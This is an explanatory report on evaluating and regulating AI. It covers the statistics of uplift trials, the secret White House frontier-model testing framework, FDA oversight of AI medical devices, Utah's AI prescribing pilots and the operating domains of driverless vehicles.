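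The method works for benefits as well as dangers. Under the AI Action Plan, as NIST (2026) summarises it, NIST is to help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in particular fields. The centre's November 2026 draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, therefore has a neutral title, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "Uplift" is slightly misleading, since some trials find that people do worse with AI.

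Suppose researchers give 80 junior technicians a day to find a security flaw planted in a practice program. Half of them may use a new model. Twelve of the 40 with the model succeed, and six of the 40 without it. Twice as many people succeeded with the model, which would make a striking headline. The difference is 30% minus 15%, or 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 0.092

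Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 18 points either way, so the interval runs from about −3 to +33 points. The data are compatible with the model slightly lowering the success rate, making no difference, or tripling it.

More participants would narrow the interval. If the true rates were 30% and 15%, a trial would need about 118 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few trials are that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies they had worked on. Those studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people, split evenly, would miss a difference between 30% and 15% about half the time.

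Size isn't the only difficulty. Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity that they threaten, and the technicians' trial could suffer from all three kinds:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The study measures what the decision depends on | Finding one planted flaw may be a poor stand-in for carrying out an attack |
| Internal | The model, and nothing else, caused the difference | Technicians in the group without the model may secretly use another one |
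| External | The result holds for other people and at other times | Volunteers may give up sooner than criminals, and next year's technicians may be better at using AI |

Medical trials face similar problems, but a drug stays the same during a trial. A developer can change a model or its safety filters during a study, so early and late participants receive different treatments. Researchers can avoid this by using one fixed version throughout the study.

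It is also difficult to decide what the group without the model may use. Banning all AI gives a clean comparison, but working without any AI is now rare. Allowing last year's models gives a better idea of what the new release adds, but the measured uplift will be smaller.

It's also getting harder to find people who will work without AI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but later concluded that its results were unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers declined to take part because they would have to do some of their tasks without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the estimated benefit too low. METR also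 cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

The result of a sound trial can go out of date as models improve. In a 2025 laboratory study, language models gave novices no clear advantage in practical biology. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot convey. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models do better. At least part of the reassuring result was therefore due to the weaknesses of mid-2025 models, and it would be a mistake to rely on it when deciding about a model released in late 2026.

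For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Published studies often leave out details of their methods. Some of this caution is sensible when the subject is biological weapons, but it prevents other researchers from checking whether the task was realistic or what the comparison group was allowed to use.

### The unpublished framework

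President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models in June 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order provides for a process to identify frontier models. Companies may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order stresses that participation is voluntary and that developers remain free to advance their technology.

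Thirty days is enough time to run automated benchmarks and have specialists probe a model. A government reviewer would find it very difficult to recruit more than 200 suitable people for a controlled trial, run it and analyse the results in that time. The reviewer will therefore probably have plenty of evidence about what the model can do by itself, but much less about what it enables people to do. Trials on earlier models could provide some of the missing evidence, as could testing after release, which the centre's agreements allow.

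The administration finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that outsiders cannot tell what standards the government is asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a review took place. The public learns about the reviews only from companies that choose to discuss them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

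The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works on election security there, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law, and saw the secrecy as part of a wider lack of openness.

There are good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and a detailed account of a model's skill with pathogens could help someone who wants to cause harm. But these reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. In its face recognition tests, NIST withholds the photographs but publishes the metrics, the method and the error rates. The White House could keep its test questions secret and still publish the kinds of risk it tests for, the level of risk it considers worrying and what it does when a model reaches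 that level.

### Who sets the threshold

Developers currently set most of the public thresholds for themselves. As Paskov and colleagues note, leading companies have adopted safety policies that tie their precautions to evaluation results, and laws in California and New York require public reporting on safety evaluations. A company that sets its own limit knows its model better than anyone else, but it also loses money if the model fails the evaluation. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack have no say in where the limit is set.

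The centre has the expertise to advise on a threshold, but choosing one involves more than measurement. The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, so a limit based only on that ability would block both groups. Conditions of use can separate them better. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available. Anthropic set this operating condition itself, but a sector regulator might impose a similar one.

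Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide what to do when the evidence is uncertain. In the technicians' trial, the interval for uplift ran from −3 to +33 points. The developer could release that model under a rule that delays models only when a trial has demonstrated uplift, but would have to wait under a rule that requires a trial to rule out an uplift of more than 10 points. Under the second rule, even a model that made no difference would need a trial with about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. The rule would place a large burden on harmless models to catch dangerous ones, which may be reasonable for biological weapons and excessive for spam.

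A limit on uplift can also weaken over time if each new model is compared with the models already available. Suppose the government allows an uplift of up to five percentage points. Five successive releases could each add four points and pass, raising people's success rate by 20 points in total. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would prevent this, but a developer might then have to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to what anyone can already download.

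An agency with legal authority has to make these choices for a medical device or a car, or at least take responsibility for them. The White House may have made some of them for frontier models in its framework, but a company can decline to take part. Several bills in Congress would make review compulsory.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a CNA report citing the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White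 House decision-making on AI.

That reason is plausible because a reviewer who finds something alarming 10 days before a release needs to reach someone who can act, and the centre has no power to stop the release. Intelligence agencies may also respond faster to a request from the White House than to one from a laboratory in the Commerce Department.

The drawback is some loss of independence. The White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has promised not to burden them with regulation. If its staff also direct the people who run the tests, they could influence which risks the centre looks for or how it words an awkward finding. This could happen without dishonesty, since evaluators can reasonably choose among many prompts, comparison groups and margins of error, and pressure could affect any of those choices.

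It is not unusual for the same organisation to measure and decide. NHTSA does both for cars, but it publishes its standards and test data, so a carmaker or consumer group can challenge them. Publishing the framework, or at least the parts that would not help an attacker, would allow a similar check on frontier models and make it less important who employs the evaluators.

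## Medical devices: approval for a stated use

Manufacturers need the FDA's permission before they can sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. NIST's testing centre has no such power over frontier models. The manufacturer has to state what the device is for, and that stated use largely determines the evidence the FDA asks for. For software that measures lung nodules for a radiologist, the manufacturer has to show that the measurements are accurate. If it also wants the software to tell patients that their scans are clear, it has to show that the software rarely misses a cancer when no radiologist checks the scans.

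### How a claim becomes a limit

A device's intended use is its general purpose, which the FDA infers mainly from the manufacturer's labelling, advertising and other statements. The indications for use name the condition the device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. The labelling adds instructions, warnings and any restriction to prescription use.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in Class II, the middle one, and reach the market through a 510(k) notification. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise different questions about safety. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can take a route called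 De Novo. Class III devices generally need a full approval, usually with clinical studies.

In a 510(k), the FDA compares a new device with one already legally on the market, so there is no single accuracy figure that every AI device must reach. The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria for its tests, and FDA reviewers accept them or ask for more. Broader claims need more evidence, which gives companies a commercial reason to start with a narrow one.

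These limits restrict the manufacturer more than the doctor. A company breaks federal law if it promotes a device for a use the FDA has not cleared, but a doctor can generally use a lawfully sold device "off label", on their own judgement. A hospital that runs software cleared only for adults on a 15-year-old's scan may not be breaking any device law, even though nobody has shown the FDA that the software works on teenagers.

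### One device, line by line

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it as a Class II device on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the app's maker calls it the first cleared software in which patients interact directly with a large language model. The conditions below come from the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device.

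| Condition | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| Patients are at least 18 and have a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | The app does not make the diagnosis. The labelling rules out type 1 diabetes by name. |
| Patients log blood glucose, meals, symptoms and whether they took their medication, by hand, voice or text. A glucose meter or monitor can also send readings. | The instructions depend partly on what patients remember and report. |
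| A trained healthcare provider sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the glucose targets | The clinician sets the limits in advance and need not approve each dose. |
| The provider also sets safety protocols for high or low blood sugar that is not an emergency | Someone who is losing consciousness needs an ambulance, not the app. |
| Patients can use it at home or in a healthcare setting | Often no professional is present when the patient acts on an instruction. |
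| It is available only on prescription | A clinician has to decide that it suits this patient. |

The FDA cleared UpDoc's software, which tells people how much insulin to take, on lighter evidence than a reader might expect. The agency entered "Not applicable" under both clinical studies and non-clinical performance. It relied on the software documentation and on usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. This was possible because the predicate, the d-Nav System, already had the same intended use, users and settings. The predicate route also placed UpDoc's clearance under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function.

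The FDA does not mention a language model in its summary. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the consultancy Innolitics interprets the device as a conversational interface to a fixed clinical protocol, in which the language model turns speech into data and ordinary rules calculate the dose. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which contradicts the company's claim. The disagreement may be about whether a conversational interface counts as regulated use of generative AI.

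Speech recognition errors in the front end would still matter. A patient who reports a glucose of 116 needs a different instruction from one who reports 160, and even a perfect dosing rule will give the wrong instruction if it receives the wrong number. The summary contains no error rate for this step.

### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which makes improving software slow. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for a set of future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA authorised such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated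 Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

UpDoc's plan has six categories of change. The company may, for example, add Spanish instructions for patients or accept glucose readings from a new monitor, provided the imported values exactly match manually entered ones. It may not let a language model calculate the dose, because every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Opening the app to people with type 1 diabetes would also need a new submission, since it would change the indications for use.

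The company may also make changes more substantial than a translation, such as raising the maximum dose that a clinician can configure or adding meal dosing based on carbohydrate counting. But no change may alter "core clinical decision-making". It isn't obvious when a new dosing feature would do that, and the answer presumably depends on the detailed protocol that the FDA reviewed.

Every update must also pass all of the company's software tests, but the value of this rule depends on what the tests cover. If no test includes a patient who logs the same breakfast twice, an update could pass them all and still recommend insulin for two breakfasts. Clinical experts must also review changes, which gives the company another chance to catch such an error.

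None of the six categories covers replacing the language model. The company would have to assess that change under the ordinary rules.

### Standards and guidance

UpDoc's summary cites one technical standard, IEC 62304, which sets out how to develop and maintain medical device software. A manufacturer that follows it can show that it has a test for each requirement and has dealt with each known fault. The standard does not specify which dosing errors a patient can tolerate. The summary also cites FDA guidance on usability and cybersecurity. NIST's publications inform the cybersecurity guidance, but the summary cites no NIST method for evaluating AI.

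The FDA also develops its own evaluation methods. Its device centre has begun a research collaboration on tools for assessing the reliability of AI devices, according to the University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. NIST's statistical methods could help, but the FDA would still have to judge how wide a margin of error is acceptable for insulin dosing.

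The agency's guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach. Much of it is also unfinished:

- **Change control plans.** The guidance is final. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA broadened it from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general. The current edition is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).
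- **AI-enabled devices over their whole life.** The main document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026. The agency had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it made AI guidance a priority, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.
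- **Performance in real use.** There is no guidance yet. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure it, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* reports.

The gap in the last item is large. The FDA observed that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how a device will behave in a working hospital. By then the agency had authorised 1,250 AI-enabled devices, according to Medical Device Network. NIST's survey of monitoring, AI 800-4, found that other fields are also short of settled methods.

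### Sepsis alerts and software outside the rules

Some software that influences treatment never goes to the FDA. In 2016 Congress exempted certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
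3. It supports a health professional's decisions, not a patient's.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A lot can go wrong when nobody enforces the conditions for using software. One example is a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered the model as part of its record systems, where it calculated each patient's risk from data already in the record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without any FDA review of its accuracy.

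Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

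The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and still raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, partly because sepsis was uncommon. Epic had reported a 76% to 83% chance that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. In Michigan the chance was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. That may be fair, but tuning is then a condition of use, and nobody had required the hospitals to meet it. The study covered only one health system, so it could not establish how the model performed elsewhere, but it did show that a hospital couldn't safely assume the supplier's figures applied to its own patients.

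Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. That year, the FDA's listed examples of devices included software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route. The tool is indicated only for adults in an emergency department or hospital when clinicians already suspect an infection and have ordered a blood culture. Sepsis is more common in that narrower group, so an alert is more likely to be right.

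Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found another weakness in how these models had been tested. They reported in 2024 that Epic's original model did little better than chance when they counted only the predictions it made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture. A model can look accurate by picking up signs that doctors are already worried, but it is useful as an early warning only if it identifies patients before the doctors do.

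In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the exemption in new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that this guidance replaces the 2022 version. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, presented the change as a way to cut unnecessary regulation of AI. The FDA did not ask for public comment before making the change, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for a revision of this size.

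A sensible argument for the change is that software should not have to invent alternatives when only one treatment is appropriate. But the exemption, like the federal one for résumé screening, relies heavily on human review, and a clinician with 30 patients may accept the one answer on the screen. A hospital that wants to know how often this happens will probably have to measure it itself.

### Testing the radiologist and the software together

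A Swedish trial of breast screening measured the combined performance of radiologists and software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked.

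| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were equally common in both groups, and the AI arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%. Testing the software alone on stored images could not have produced these results, because they depend on which examinations got a second reader and on how the radiologists responded to the marks on the screen.

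The sensitivity figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because finding more cancers raises them even if some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better measure, since many of these are aggressive tumours that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers had decided in advance that the new arrangement would pass if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, and would have failed on the same data if the margin had been 15%.

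The trial supports a claim about this software when Swedish radiologists use it in place of double reading. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is often no second reading to replace. An American clinic that added the software would usually be comparing it with one radiologist reading alone. The clinic might find more cancers, or it might mainly get more suspicious marks to examine. The FDA would need evidence from American clinics before it could accept the Swedish figures as support for a claim about using the software there.

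### When one device has many uses

Indications for use are hard to write for a chatbot that will discuss a rash, a blood test and a chest pain in the same conversation. The FDA has sought advice on this since November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting, on devices that use generative AI. At a second meeting in November 2025, on mental health devices, experts wanted a clearer distinction between products that people buy directly and those that a clinician prescribes and supervises, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*.

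On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft or final guidance, and the FDA does not address whether current law would allow the approaches in it. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by the October deadline.

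The paper proposes to grade each function of a device on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, from giving general information to acting by itself, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on both scales. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because software that begins a chat with general facts can end up telling someone what to do.

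For the evidence, the FDA borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors. Nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet. Examiners test knowledge and judgement on a sample, and then supervisors watch the doctor work. A manufacturer would similarly begin with benchmarks in up to ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, calculating doses and treating demographic groups equally well. Sending every patient to an emergency department would count as a failure. The next step, "clinical confirmation", has five forms:

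1. The manufacturer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device runs in a clinic, but nobody treating patients sees its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

Riskier functions would need stronger evidence, and many devices would not need the fifth. Tests would be run on the finished product, as in NIST's ARIA programme, and not on the foundation model (the general-purpose model inside it) alone. Eglovitch (2026) also reports this in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

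The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a sample of benchmark questions may be weaker evidence of a language model's untested abilities than of a doctor's. An examiner can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions about drug interactions also knows the easy ones, but NIST's results on science questions suggest that this assumption is unsafe for language models. Testing on realistic cases partly makes up for this, which is a reason not to let manufacturers stop at the benchmarks.

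The FDA has not set a pass mark. For answers with no single correct form, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. If, for example, the median clinician gives acceptable advice in 88% of cases and a panel does so in 97%, a device that does so in 92% would meet the median-clinician standard but not the panel standard. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the FDA's paper for not explaining how manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how its grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which functions would count as devices. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly need a new law.

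Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is asking whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is the most contentious idea, and Innolitics strongly favours it. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has an interest because it sells regulatory services to such companies, but it is right about the limits of studies before release.

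A smaller test before release is justified only if monitoring afterward is good enough to find what the test would miss. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000. A test of 1,000 conversations before release has about a 39% chance of including at least one such case. After release, with 50,000 conversations a month, about 25 patients would get dangerous advice in the first month. If clinicians reviewed a random 500 of those conversations, they would have only a 22% chance of seeing any of the 25 cases. To justify the smaller test, monitoring would have to focus on risky conversations or cover many more conversations overall. Any dangerous advice it found would already have reached a patient.

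Updates are a further problem, because the company that makes the foundation model can change it without asking the device manufacturer. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls could detect such changes. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file with details such as training data, known failures and promises to announce updates. A device manufacturer could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its own product was safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose so much, and a developer that makes most of its money elsewhere may choose not to take part.

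### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying something that the FDA's paper only discusses. States license doctors and decide who may prescribe drugs, while the FDA regulates the software as a device. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a state rule for a particular company for a limited time. The company must still meet every other legal requirement, and the office says that an agreement is not an endorsement of the product.

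The first prescribing pilot, in January 2026, allowed the startup Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure is less reassuring for renewals because most are routine. If doctors approve 97 requests in 100, software that approves everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss every patient who should have stopped the drug. Utah's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it and that the pilot put residents at risk. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from it.

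On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health went further and began issuing new prescriptions, for acne. The patient scans their face with an app and enters their medical history. The software grades the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The operating conditions are unusually clear:

- **Patients:** adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions.
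- **Treatments:** eight creams, gels and other topical medicines. The software cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes severe birth defects.
- **Reporting:** the company must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours, and report how often the AI and the reviewing physicians agree.
- **Time:** one year, with a possible extension of two more.

Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a weekly sample, while *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

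Much of the system's safety comes from its short drug list. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a wrong choice will usually do little damage. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, does not think AI that practises medicine alone can meet the high standards it should be held to. His objection is stronger for drugs that can kill than for acne cream. But the company hopes to expand, and Fadul mentioned extending the acne service to patients as young as 13.

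The stages are weaker than they look because, in HealthDay's account, supervision relaxes once enough patients have gone through, with no minimum rate of agreement between the AI and the doctors. Two other Utah pilots, for refilling medicines and for pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. That rule is safer because someone has to look at the results before giving permission. The agreement rate could also mislead, since a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a reasonable cream they wouldn't have picked themselves. Utah would learn more if physicians wrote down their own choice for some patients before seeing the AI's.

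Even if physicians found no unsafe prescriptions in the first stage, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 prescriptions, or 0.6% after 500, at 95% confidence. Later checks cover a smaller share of prescriptions. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and five go to people who should not have had them, perhaps because they answered a question about pregnancy wrongly. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, and a physician who reviewed one of them might see only the same wrong answer.

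## Automated driving: roads, weather and speed as limits

While Nolla's limits in Utah mostly concern patients and drugs, the limits on a driverless taxi are mostly physical, such as particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Together they make up the taxi's operational design domain (ODD). J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function" (reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023).

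J3016 also sorts automation into levels. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human intervention as long as it stays inside its domain, while a vehicle at Level 5, the highest level, could drive anywhere. Today's robotaxis are Level 4.

### Writing out a domain

A domain can be very small. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that stays in a defined area, drives only in daylight and never exceeds 25 mph. A commercial taxi service needs a much longer description, and the international standard ISO 34503 supplies a taxonomy for writing one, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. For a hypothetical service it might look like this:

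| Condition | Inside the domain | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 60 square miles of mapped city, without the port | The software rejects any route that crosses the boundary |
| Roads | Paved public streets with limits up to 45 mph, no motorways | The software plans around other roads |
| Speed | The posted limit, or 35 mph in heavy rain | The car slows when its sensors detect heavy rain |
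| Weather | Dry or raining, with no snow, ice or thick fog | The company stops taking bookings, and cars on the road pull over |
| Time | All hours | No limit applies |
| Events | Roadworks, fire engines and stopped school buses, but no flooded streets | The car stops before the water and contacts remote staff |

Limits on where the car can drive are easy to enforce because the car can track its location. Weather limits are harder to enforce because fog can set in during a trip. In its guidance, the University of York therefore asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control to a human driver or, if there isn't one, by reaching what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way.

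Stopping isn't always safe, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can trap an ambulance behind it. In July 2026 NHTSA raised concerns with developers about driverless vehicles that had impeded first responders, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would use its enforcement powers if the problem continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

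### Who sets the limits

The company writes the domain. Whether anybody else can hold the company to it depends largely on the state.

California has some of the stricter rules. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars must describe the domain in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it. It needs a separate permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV can also take a permit away, and in October 2023 it suspended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into the car's path.

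Texas took a lighter approach. In 2017 it barred cities and other local bodies from regulating automated vehicles, and it did not pass a law requiring driverless operators to get state authorisation until 2025. A Texas school district that objects to how a robotaxi drives can complain or go to court, but it can't set conditions on the robotaxi's operation.

NHTSA regulates the vehicle but does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none includes a test of whether a computer can drive. To oversee automated driving, the agency relies mainly on an order that requires companies to report crashes, on investigations, and on recalls, which usually come after something has gone wrong.

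The main exception concerns vehicles that cannot meet the standards. Zoox, an Amazon company, needs an exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In a 2025 demonstration exemption, NHTSA came close to defining an operational design domain by confining the vehicles to listed routes and areas, at no more than the posted speed limits. It also barred Zoox from charging fares.

Zoox's two-year commercial exemption, the first for a robotaxi, took effect on 31 July 2026. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public. Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel* reports that the company must publish maps of its operating areas and keep its remote operators in the United States. It must also report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA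 will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the technology matures.

According to Carrier Management (2026), Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". In other words, NHTSA could judge the equipment before granting the exemption and is using the conditions to learn about the driving. It can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. Zoox still needs state permits where the law requires them, as it does in California, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

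### Federal rules in late 2026

Most of NHTSA's current rulemaking removes obstacles created by rules that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that have no manual controls. The required stopping distance would stay the same, but NHTSA would measure it from the moment the computer sends the braking command, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. In October NHTSA proposed changes to the lighting standard, including rules for optional cyan lamps that tell other road users a car is driving itself. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop for early December on exemptions and modernising the standards.

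There is still no federal test of driving ability. On the day of the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme it had proposed in January 2025 for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. A month later it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to gather data for the first national performance standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) says the project is meant to replace the present patchwork with one national standard. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving systems before the end of the Trump administration. The agency also plans to ask the public how it should assess these systems, including the areas where they drive without a human.

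Members of Congress have proposed two different approaches. The Stay in Your Lane Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make each manufacturer define its domain and forbid its vehicles to drive outside it. The House's SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise each manufacturer's annual cap on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 and require a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

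### NIST's operating envelope

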